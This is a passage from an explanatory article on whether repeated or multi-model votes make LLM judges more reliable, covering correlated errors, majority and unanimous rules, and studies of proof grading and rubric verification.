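The two limits come from averaging 2q² − q and 3q − 2q² over all wrong candidates. The first expression is at most 0 when q is at most one half, and at most 1 otherwise. The second is always at least 0, and is at least 1 when q is one half or more. With f = 0.3 and A = 0.21, the floor could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. More calls per candidate narrow this range. With nine calls, the groups at 0.1 and 0.9 would produce mostly candidates with zero to two or seven to nine acceptances, while the groups at 0 and 0.7 would produce many candidates with none and a cluster around six.

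The test would be unreliable if it used the judge's own majority verdict instead of human marks, because the majority can be wrong. On a wrong candidate with q = 0.9, nine calls in ten are wrong, but only the tenth disagrees with the majority. In the example with two groups, single calls would appear wrong 10% of the time instead of 30%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated judges whose repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.9. Majority votes badly underestimated the judges' error rates, and a statistical model designed for correlated votes did only slightly better.

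### Assuming a shape for the propensities

Researchers who have only a few calls per candidate often assume that q follows a particular type of distribution. Iyengar and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) both use the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, each fixed by two numbers, such as its average and the correlation r. If the average is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.57, about 28% of candidates have a q above one half. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the Beta distribution predicted the accuracy of real repeated votes much better than assuming independent votes did.

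Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a bell curve instead. Each vote depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all voters and partly the voter's own. With unlimited votes the individual parts cancel out and the common part remains. For a false-positive rate f below one half, the floor is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. This ρ is not the same number as r, the correlation between the errors themselves. With f = 30%, the floor is 12% for ρ = 0.2, 25% for ρ = 0.6 and 29% for ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, voting stops making any difference, and Li and Hai found that repeated calls to one model typically had a ρ close to 1.

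These assumptions rule out some of the worst cases. In Li and Hai's formula, the floor never exceeds the single-call rate when that rate is below one half. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, proves a similar result for three votes with a Beta curve. As the correlation between votes rises from 0 to 1, the three-vote error rate of a judge that errs on 30% of single calls rises from 21.6% to 30%. Neither formula could describe the judge with q = 0.6 on half of the wrong candidates, whose error rate rises towards 50% with more votes.

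Correlation can also do less harm than these curves suggest. Sasahara and colleagues describe three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.5, exactly two with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.2. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.52, yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* explains that this can happen because correlations describe pairs of voters, while the accuracy of a three-voter majority also depends on how often all three are right together.

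### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

A majority vote ignores the occasional rejection of a wrong candidate with q = 0.9. The unanimous rule, which accepts a candidate only if all k calls accept it, makes use of that rejection. A candidate passes with probability q^k, so the false-positive rate is the average of q^k over wrong candidates. For the two groups and nine calls this is

0.75 × 0.1^9 + 0.25 × 0.9^9 = 9.7%

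which is well below the 25% floor for majority votes. But a correct candidate now fails if even one call rejects it. If every correct candidate has q = 0.95, a single call rejects 5% of them, and nine calls under the unanimous rule reject 1 − 0.95^9 = 37%.

| Calls | Majority: false positives | Majority: false negatives | Unanimous: false positives | Unanimous: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
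| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 25.4% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 25.0% | under 0.1% | 9.7% | 37.0% |

With unlimited calls, the unanimous rule accepts only candidates with q = 1. It rejects every candidate that the judge has any chance of rejecting on a single call, including correct ones.

A developer can also choose a threshold in between. If at least eight of the nine calls must accept, the false-positive rate is 19.4% and the false-negative rate is 7.1%. Li and Hai show that the best threshold depends on how common wrong candidates are and how harmful each kind of error is, and that it gets stricter as false acceptances become more harmful.

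Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half of them correct. Switching from the majority rule to the unanimous rule with nine calls avoids about 77 false acceptances and adds about 185 false rejections. The switch is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates are correct, the same switch avoids about 150 false acceptances and adds about seven false rejections. It is then worthwhile even if a false rejection is 20 times as bad as a false acceptance. Real judges may have different propensities, so these figures don't show how well the unanimous rule works in practice.

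Unanimity can also be weaker evidence than independent votes would provide. In this example, if half of the candidates are correct, a candidate accepted by all nine calls still has a 13% chance of being wrong. With independent votes and the same single-call error rates, that chance would be about 1 in 32,000. Li and Hai prove that differences in q between wrong candidates raise the false-positive rate of the unanimous rule, because the average of q^k is never smaller than the k-th power of the average q. Differences between correct candidates raise the true-positive rate for the same reason, so unanimity is weaker evidence only if the false-positive rate rises by the larger factor. It does in this example, because every correct candidate has the same q and the true-positive rate doesn't rise.

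In Dietrich and List's model, some doubt remains however many jurors vote, because jurors follow misleading evidence as reliably as good evidence. Dietrich and List write that if a court requires more certainty than the evidence can provide, even a unanimous jury of ten million isn't enough to convict.

### When extra votes lower precision

People who use a judge to filter solutions often care most about precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Write F(k) for the share of wrong candidates and T(k) for the share of correct candidates that a vote of k calls accepts. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, the precision formula becomes

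precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × F(k) / T(k))

For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio F(k)/T(k). Iyengar concludes that k votes give lower precision than a single call exactly when

F(k) / F(1) > T(k) / T(1)

In words, extra votes lower precision if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

Voting can therefore increase false positives without lowering precision. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong candidates have q = 0.75 and the other 40% have q = 0.05. A single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates and unlimited votes accept 60%, so false acceptances grow by a factor of 1.28. Suppose 40% of all candidates are correct. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and never accepts the rest, voting leaves true acceptances at 90%, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct candidate has q = 0.6, unlimited votes raise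 true acceptances from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Under this condition, precision can fall even when voting reduces false acceptances, for example if voting reduces them by 10% but reduces true acceptances by 20%. In the example with two groups, taking the majority of nine votes lowers the false acceptance rate from 30% to 25% and raises the true acceptance rate from 95% to almost 100%, so precision must rise. If half of the candidates are correct, it rises from 76% to 80%.

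Iyengar states the condition for majority votes on one problem, but the algebra is the same for the unanimous rule, under which too many calls can lower precision. Suppose that the judge always accepts a particular 5% of wrong candidates, accepts the other wrong candidates with probability q = 0.25 per call, and accepts every correct candidate with q = 0.95. If half of the candidates are correct, a single call has a precision of 77%. Requiring nine unanimous acceptances raises precision to 93%, but requiring 100 lowers it to 11%, because fewer than 1% of correct candidates pass all 100 calls, while the 5% of wrong candidates that are always accepted still pass. Li and Hai make the same point about committees, where unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared mistake if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

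Iyengar's condition applies when the generator can keep producing candidates until the judge accepts one. When the number of attempts is limited, precision is not the only thing that matters, because a stricter vote may reject every candidate and leave the system without an answer.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise correlated votes with a single number, the effective number of votes. The question is how many independent votes would have an average as stable as that of the k correlated ones. If each vote has variance v and each pair of votes has correlation r, the average of k votes has variance

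(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The k votes are equivalent to k independent votes when r is 0 and to a single vote when r is 1. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r. For the two groups of wrong candidates, where r is about 0.57, three votes are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes and nine to 1.6, with a limit of about 1.75.

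The formula comes from survey statistics and also applies to panels of different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the average correlation over all pairs of judges and found that nine models were worth about two independent votes. Using the average assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so Kohli repeated the calculation with a method that doesn't need this assumption and got almost the same result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula directly compares the variances of average errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance, which isn't true of a panel that mixes strong and weak judges.

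The effective number of votes describes averages, so it can't be used to predict how often a majority will be wrong. A judge that accepts wrong candidates with propensities of 0.1 and 0.9 can have the same single-call rate (30%) and correlation (0.57) as one with propensities of 0 and 0.7. Both have at most 1.75 effective votes, but the first has a floor of 25% and the second has a floor of 43%. A high effective number doesn't guarantee a lower error rate either. If a judge accepts every wrong candidate with probability 0.6, nine calls give nine effective votes, but taking the majority raises the false-positive rate from 60% to 73.3%.

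The correlation r also depends on which candidates are used to calculate it. Suppose every wrong candidate has q = 0.3 and every correct one has q = 0.95. Within each group the votes are independent, so both error rates fall towards zero as the number of votes grows. But r calculated from an equal mixture of the two groups is about 0.11, because errors are more common on wrong candidates than on correct ones. The formula then implies that no number of calls is worth more than about nine independent votes, even though this judge's error rates have no floor.

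## What repeated votes have done for real AI judges

Repeated votes have helped some real judges and made no difference for others, and the same judges can get different results on different questions. Iyengar found this with the eight language models whose GPQA verdicts appeared earlier, which had also judged Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to the competition problems in MATH-500.

### The same judges on two sets of questions

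Each "call" in this analysis picks one of the eight recorded verdicts at random. If six of the eight judges accepted a solution, a call accepts it with probability 0.75, which is the solution's acceptance propensity q. The experiment therefore tests a mixed panel of models and doesn't show how often any one model would change its verdict if asked again.

On MATH-500, a single call accepted 50.7% of wrong solutions and 93.1% of correct ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong solutions and 95.5% of correct ones. Balanced accuracy stayed at 71% despite the eight extra calls.

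The reason is how the judges' mistakes were spread across the solutions. About a third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If exactly six judges accepted a solution, a majority vote of nine raises the chance of accepting it from 75% to 95%. If only two did, the vote lowers that chance from 25% to 5%. These effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, but on GPQA voting reduced false acceptances by a quarter.

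| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | up by 5% | down by 25% |
| Correct solutions accepted | up by 3% | up by 7% |
| Average precision per question | unchanged at about 72% | up from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 candidates | almost unchanged | up 1.2 points |
| Success with 64 candidates | almost unchanged | up 4.8 points |

"Success" here means that the system generates several candidates, chooses at random among those the vote accepted, and submits a correct answer. On MATH-500, the success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. False acceptances grew by a larger factor than true ones, which is when extra votes lower precision. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but gains on the others offset this.

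Votes helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, the easier set. With one judge call per candidate, success was between 46% and 49% on GPQA and about 81% on MATH-500. Perhaps the mistakes a model still makes on easier problems are natural slips that other models also overlook, but Iyengar didn't test this.

Even on GPQA, making nine judge calls per candidate was often a poor use of money. If a judge call costs as much as generating a candidate, a budget of 16 units buys eight candidates with one call each, but only one candidate with nine calls. Averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units, always making nine calls left success 3.8 points below the best available plan, compared with 2.6 points for always making one call. A forecast that used the same judge error rates for every question also overestimated the benefit of repeated votes, predicting a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice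 the real gain.

These judges are fairly old. Their verdicts come from the 2025 release of Weaver, a project that combines many weak verifiers. Judges that accept half of all wrong solutions are poor by current standards. GPT-5, for example, rejected nearly all the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify. The MATH-500 figures may not apply to a judge like that, because it produces fewer false positives for a vote to remove or amplify.

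The wrong solutions in MATH-500 could also be detected. A system that submitted the candidate with the highest combined Weaver score succeeded on 86% to 93% of the problems. Part of that gain may come from picking the top candidate instead of a random accepted one. On GPQA, the same method succeeded about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge call.

### Sixteen grades from one model

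*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested repeated calls to one model. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors in them, such as unjustified steps and misapplied theorems. Human experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. In the results below, the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The researchers had each judge grade each solution 16 times and used the most common grade.

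For Gemini 3 Pro, a vote over 16 grades was no better than a single grade. The vote matched the human grade on 34.0% of the solutions, compared with 36.2% for a single grade, a difference of about one solution. All 16 grades agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so voting could make a difference on only ten. Single grades were too high by an average of 1.35 points, and the vote was too high by 1.38.

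In two examples, the model repeatedly gave grades that were too high. The experts gave one solution 5 points, but the model gave it 7 in all 16 attempts. In one attempt, it flagged an incorrect index in the algebra but dismissed it as a typing error. For another solution, the correct grade was 0, but the most common grade was 6. The model marked the opening definition as wrong, yet gave full credit to two later steps that depended on it.

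Results for other models were mixed. The agreement score in the table, quadratic weighted kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The agreement score between the two human annotators was 0.76.

| Judge | Agreement with experts, average single attempt | Agreement with experts, vote of 16 | Points too generous, average single attempt | Points too generous, vote of 16 |
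|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 2.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

GPT-5's result is the most informative. Voting removed some of the random variation in its grades, which brought them closer to the experts' overall, but they were still almost a full point too high on average. GPT-4o's grades were so consistently too high that voting could not improve them. With only 48 solutions, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

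Ospanov and colleagues report that voting improved agreement by about 5% on average across the models, but they compared each vote with a single attempt, which can be unusually good or bad. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.28 with voting and 0.20 on the attempt they used. Its attempts averaged 0.28, so voting gained nothing over an average attempt.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0.1, which suppresses the variation that votes are meant to average out. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens likelier. Two possible next tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 would have probabilities of about 98% and 2% at 0.1. Sixteen calls then tend to follow much the same reasoning, which is how Ospanov and colleagues explain the small difference between one call and many. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about voting at ordinary temperatures. A higher temperature might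 have turned some repeated mistakes into occasional ones, which a vote can correct, but it wouldn't have helped on solutions that the model overgrades on most calls at any temperature.

Changing the grading prompt made more difference than repeating it. When Kimi K2.5 had the marking scheme, all 16 of its attempts gave 7 points to a solution worth 0. Without the scheme or the reference solution, it gave the same solution an average of 0.69 points. The researchers chose this example because the gap was unusually large, but it shows that 16 identical verdicts can depend on the choice of prompt.

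They also had Gemini 3 Pro write a defence of each of the eight possible grades and then rate the defences. This raised its agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overgrading from 1.38 points to 0.34. The method breaks ties in favour of the lower grade, which probably accounts for some of the reduction. Still, the model could find faults that it had not penalised in 16 ordinary attempts.

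### Nine models that make the same mistakes

A panel of different models might avoid this problem, since the models differ in training and weaknesses. Kohli asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, for one verdict each at temperature zero.

In most of the tests, the judge answered short language questions instead of checking solutions to problems. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the better of two explanations for a short story. For these three datasets, a hundred people had labelled each question, and their most common label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses to a prompt, and the correct answers are fixed. Each test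 used 1,000 questions.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but made errors independently of the others. On the three language datasets, the simulation used error rates that varied with how much people agreed on a question. Real panels fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction.

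Comparing panels with the best single judge makes them look worse than they are, because identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel scored 72.0%, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. Voting therefore helped a developer who didn't know which model to trust, but far less than it would have with nine independent judges.

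On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. If their votes had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. On the other 681 questions, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still a useful sign that a label was correct.

A larger panel would hardly help. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges made the MNLI panel more accurate. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were strongly correlated with those of other judges.

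Models from different companies still made correlated errors. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes also helped little. Kohli gave more weight to more accurate judges, and tried a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

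### How much of the shared error is disputed labelling?

When the "correct" label is doubtful, several judges can give the same reasonable answer and all be marked wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. But 36 of the 51 were in the third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. On average, 35% of the annotators had given the same wrong answer as the panel. Many of the panel's answers therefore look more like minority opinions than mistakes.

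Disputed questions explain much less of the overall correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. If human disagreement were the main cause of the shared errors, most of the correlation would have remained.

The human labels can also be used to estimate how much of the correlation between the models' errors comes from some questions being more disputed than others. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred that each question had received. The simulated votes on any given question are independent, so differences between questions are the only source of correlation between their errors. Ten simulated people were equivalent to 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which the formula for effective votes converts to average correlations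 of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The models' correlations were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33, so disputed questions could account for about a fifth of the correlation on MNLI and half on AlphaNLI. These estimates are rough because people and models have different error rates.

The problem also remained where the labels were clearer. The nine models were worth 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI questions with at least 80% agreement among people, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

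Judges can also share an interpretation that differs from the annotators', even when the annotators agree among themselves. On about half of the 51 MNLI questions that every judge got wrong, the panel chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the questions. The prompt named the three labels without defining them. The models may have applied "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did, in which case a clearer prompt might have helped. Kohli tried rewording the prompt and reordering the labels, but neither changed the effective number of votes much.

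Similar doubts apply to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared five newer models that check answers against the separate criteria of a rubric. Three were language models that write an explanation with each verdict (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The test covered 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, all with human labels.

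Despite their different designs, the judges often made the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, while about 50% would be expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Larger and more expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors.

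Some of this may be a disagreement about how to rate. The human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the models read the researchers' own versions of the criteria. If those versions left out a convention the raters had followed, all the models would tend to depart from the labels in the same direction. On most of the tests with graded levels, Jev and all three language models did rate lower than people on average.

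Rounding adds to the problem. In the test with essays by English learners, the label was the average of the raters' scores, and 46.8% of these averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. The researchers rounded them up, so a model that chose the lower level was marked fully wrong even though it was off by half a point at most. The three language models matched the label on only 14% to 30% of the ratings in this test, while an individual human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters on 51%.

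Looking only at a model's most confident errors also favours doubtful labels, because when a good judge is very confident and still disagrees with a label, the label is more likely than usual to be wrong. The 96.0% figure therefore probably overstates how often judges share real mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the models agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and they acknowledge that noisy labels or a shared tendency to rate low could explain this.

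Whatever the cause, the effect is the same for a developer who wants verdicts that match human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if a decision model's least confident verdicts went to one of the three language models. Even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the correct labels, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The language models were usually wrong in the same cases as the decision model, so they could correct few of its errors.

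### Where votes remove errors

Voting works best when most of a judge's mistakes are on solutions it usually judges correctly. In *Heimdall* (2025), Shi and Jin trained a model by reinforcement learning to check solutions to competition mathematics problems. Repeated sampling raised its accuracy from 94.5% for a single verdict to 97.5%, eliminating more than half of its errors. The model must have given the right verdict on most calls for many of the solutions it sometimes got wrong.

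The results for Heimdall, Gemini 3 Pro and the MATH-500 panel are consistent. A vote can change the outcome only where calls disagree, and it improves the outcome only where most of them are right. Repeated calls to the same olympiad grader rarely disagreed. The MATH-500 judges often disagreed, but the majority was frequently wrong. Heimdall made few errors, and in a large share of those cases most calls were right.

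Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, also found that majority voting made verdicts on long documents more reliable, though each further vote helped less. They tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a particular criterion. The reports averaged about 7,000 tokens, and the coding agents' records about 49,000.

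This test has better labels than most. Two groups of annotators worked independently and agreed on 90.4% of the questions, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They had already removed criteria that depended on taste or on missing information. The best models came close to the annotators' accuracy. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with an average of 94.5% for the annotators. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%.

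Judges' shared errors show up as an error rate that levels off well above zero as votes are added. Diminishing returns alone don't prove that judges share errors, because independent votes have them too.

Voting may help with long records because a judge can miss a detail on one call and catch it on the next. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a coding assistant correctly refuses to reveal a secret key, but its refusal mentions a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep private. The judge caught the refusal but missed the leak. A majority vote helps with such a leak only if the judge catches it on more than half of its calls. If the judge catches it on four calls in ten, a majority vote will usually miss it.

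## Ways to catch the errors that majority votes miss

The unanimous rule can catch a flaw that a judge detects on only four calls in ten. With five calls, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The rule works well only if the judge rarely flags errors that aren't there.

### Rejecting a proof if any call finds a flaw

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* compared majority voting with the unanimous rule on 300 olympiad solutions from IMO-GradingBench, which human experts had graded from 0 to 7. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct. Extra calls barely changed the results of majority voting but steadily improved those of the unanimous rule. According to the paper, a single call often overlooks the error in a wrong proof, but a model that does report an error usually has sound reasons. This is true mainly of stronger models. The researchers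 reviewed 20 of Qwen3-30B's rejections of correct proofs and found 18 baseless.

Reading a whole proof a dozen times is expensive, and every reading may be equally superficial. The researchers therefore designed a progressive version:

1. The judge reads the whole proof. If it reports a serious error, the proof fails and checking stops.
2. Otherwise the software cuts the proof in half, and the judge checks each half separately, with the full proof available for context.
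3. The software keeps halving the pieces of surviving proofs until it reaches a set number of rounds or a minimum length.

One call is therefore enough to catch an obvious error, and only proofs that have passed every round so far get a close reading. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 calls. With three rounds and a minimum length of six lines, GPT-5 mini got these results on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. The 66% is calculated from a combined score that the paper reports.

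| | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 91.7% | about 66% |
| Progressive checking | 85.0% | 81.6% |

The false-positive rate fell from about 34% to 18%, while the false-negative rate rose from 8% to 15%. Balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 83%, but this could be only because the judge started out too lenient and became stricter.

Comparing progressive checking with 12 readings of the whole proof shows more clearly what the halving adds. The paper's combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table, with a maximum of 1. On the 300 solutions, GPT-5 mini scored 0.78 with one reading, 0.87 with 12 readings under the unanimous rule, and 0.85 with progressive checking. The main benefit of halving for this model was the lower cost, about 1.4 cents per proof instead of 7. Qwen3-30B scored 0.79 with progressive checking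 and 0.77 with 12 readings, and progressive checking cost less than a third as much. This suggests that close reading can find errors that repeated reading misses, but the difference is small.

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It earned 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 whole-proof readings per check, and 22 with progressive checking, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 readings. Most of the improvement came from one problem, on which the score rose from 0 to 6 or 7. On another, the score fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of checking. One attempt at each of six problems is too little data to rank the methods.

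### Three judges under two rules

The unanimous rule also works with a panel of different models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade the same 1,000 olympiad solutions. The 341 solutions with a human grade of 6 or 7 counted as correct. Each model also saw a reference solution, which made grading easier. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and true-positive rates that Grayzel reports.

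| | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.6% | 88.9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 10% |
| Majority of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% | 16% |
| All three must accept | 85.5% | 77.7% | 7% |

Switching from the majority rule to the unanimous rule avoids about 62 false acceptances and adds about 46 false rejections. On this mix of solutions, the switch is worthwhile unless a false rejection is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false acceptance.

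About one in seven of the solutions that all three judges accepted was wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 0.5% of the wrong solutions, or three of them, but they accepted about 45. Some of these may have been near misses, because the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points and had to round a score of 4 or 5 up or down.

Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the data, so he tested it on the 600 solutions he had not used to explore the method. He predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the human pass-or-fail decisions more often than any other rule, but it tied with the others at about 87%. The unanimous rule still had higher precision than the majority rule, at 86.1% compared with 77.6%. Grayzel therefore recommends unanimity when false positives are costly, but doesn't call it the best rule overall.

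### Why a new question can do more than a new rule

Requiring more acceptances rejects more correct candidates as well as more wrong ones, and making more calls doesn't change the probability q that a call accepts a given candidate. If a wrong proof has q = 0.9 and a correct one has q = 0.8, no threshold can reliably accept the correct proof and reject the wrong one.

Asking a judge a narrower question can change how often it errs. Suppose the wrong proof uses a theorem in line 12 without meeting one of its conditions. A judge that reads the whole proof might miss this nine times in ten. The same judge might catch the problem eight times in ten when asked whether the condition holds in line 12, and might raise a false alarm about a similar line in the correct proof only once in ten. A majority vote on the narrower question would then usually get both proofs right.

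Asking a verifier a pointed question may not improve its accuracy, since the question can lead it to report an error that isn't there. Someone must also know which question to ask. The method is an improvement only if it rejects more wrong candidates at the same false-negative rate.

### Proposing errors and then checking them

Nie and colleagues designed their method, OSVerify, to pass this test. One part looks for possible errors and the other decides whether each is real and serious:

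1. A model splits the solution into two parts at a natural break, then splits each part again unless it is already a single short step. With the original, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, the "proposer" sees the problem, the full solution and the piece. It lists possible errors and explains why each could invalidate the solution.
3. The "validator" receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times.
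4. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

The proposer can flag possible errors freely, because a false alarm does no harm if the validator rejects it. The score uses the maximum because one serious error invalidates a proof.

Nie and colleagues compared methods by how many wrong solutions each rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. They scored any method that exceeded this limit as if it had accepted every solution. They tested the methods on Hard2Verify, Putnam100 (108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for university students) and FirstProof-Eval (94 solutions to research problems). All the results below use gpt-oss-120b.

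| Share of wrong solutions rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous rule, 16 calls | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Best voting threshold, 16 calls | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On Putnam100, an expert who reads every solution that passes verification would see 52% fewer wrong ones with OSVerify than with the best voting threshold. On FirstProof-Eval, the expert would see 34% fewer.

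More votes could not have produced the same gain. Going from 16 to 64 calls per solution changed the share of wrong solutions that voting rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. (These figures come from a single series of votes, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table.) With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, the best voting setup rejected 41.4% of wrong solutions, while the best OSVerify setup rejected 86.2%. For the same model and the same limit on false negatives, OSVerify therefore lowers the floor on false positives.

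The unanimous rule did worse here than in the earlier olympiad experiments because those experiments gave both error rates equal weight, while Nie and colleagues allowed very few false negatives. The rule's performance also depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, it stayed within the 5% limit and rejected 82.9% of the wrong solutions, as many as the best voting threshold. OSVerify rejected 85.7%.

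The samples are small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct solutions, so a method could reject only one of them. In Putnam100, the correct solutions are official and AI models wrote all the wrong ones, so differences in style might help a judge somewhat. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on.

To check the effect of choosing thresholds this way, they set new ones using 100 other correct Putnam solutions, again aiming to reject at most 5% of correct ones. At least two of the 100 had been rejected in all 16 calls, so no voting threshold was safe and voting had to accept every solution. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting fails here partly because the judge rejects some correct proofs almost every time.

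OSVerify also misses some errors, because the validator can't confirm an error that the proposer hasn't found. On Hard2Verify, it already rejected nearly all the wrong solutions in which the proposer had found the error, so training the validator didn't help. On Putnam100, the validator was the weaker part. When the researchers allowed no false negatives, untrained OSVerify couldn't reject any solutions, because the validator kept confirming a harmless or imaginary error in at least one correct solution. Training the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors raised the share of wrong solutions rejected under this limit from 0% to 85.8%.

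### Errors in research papers

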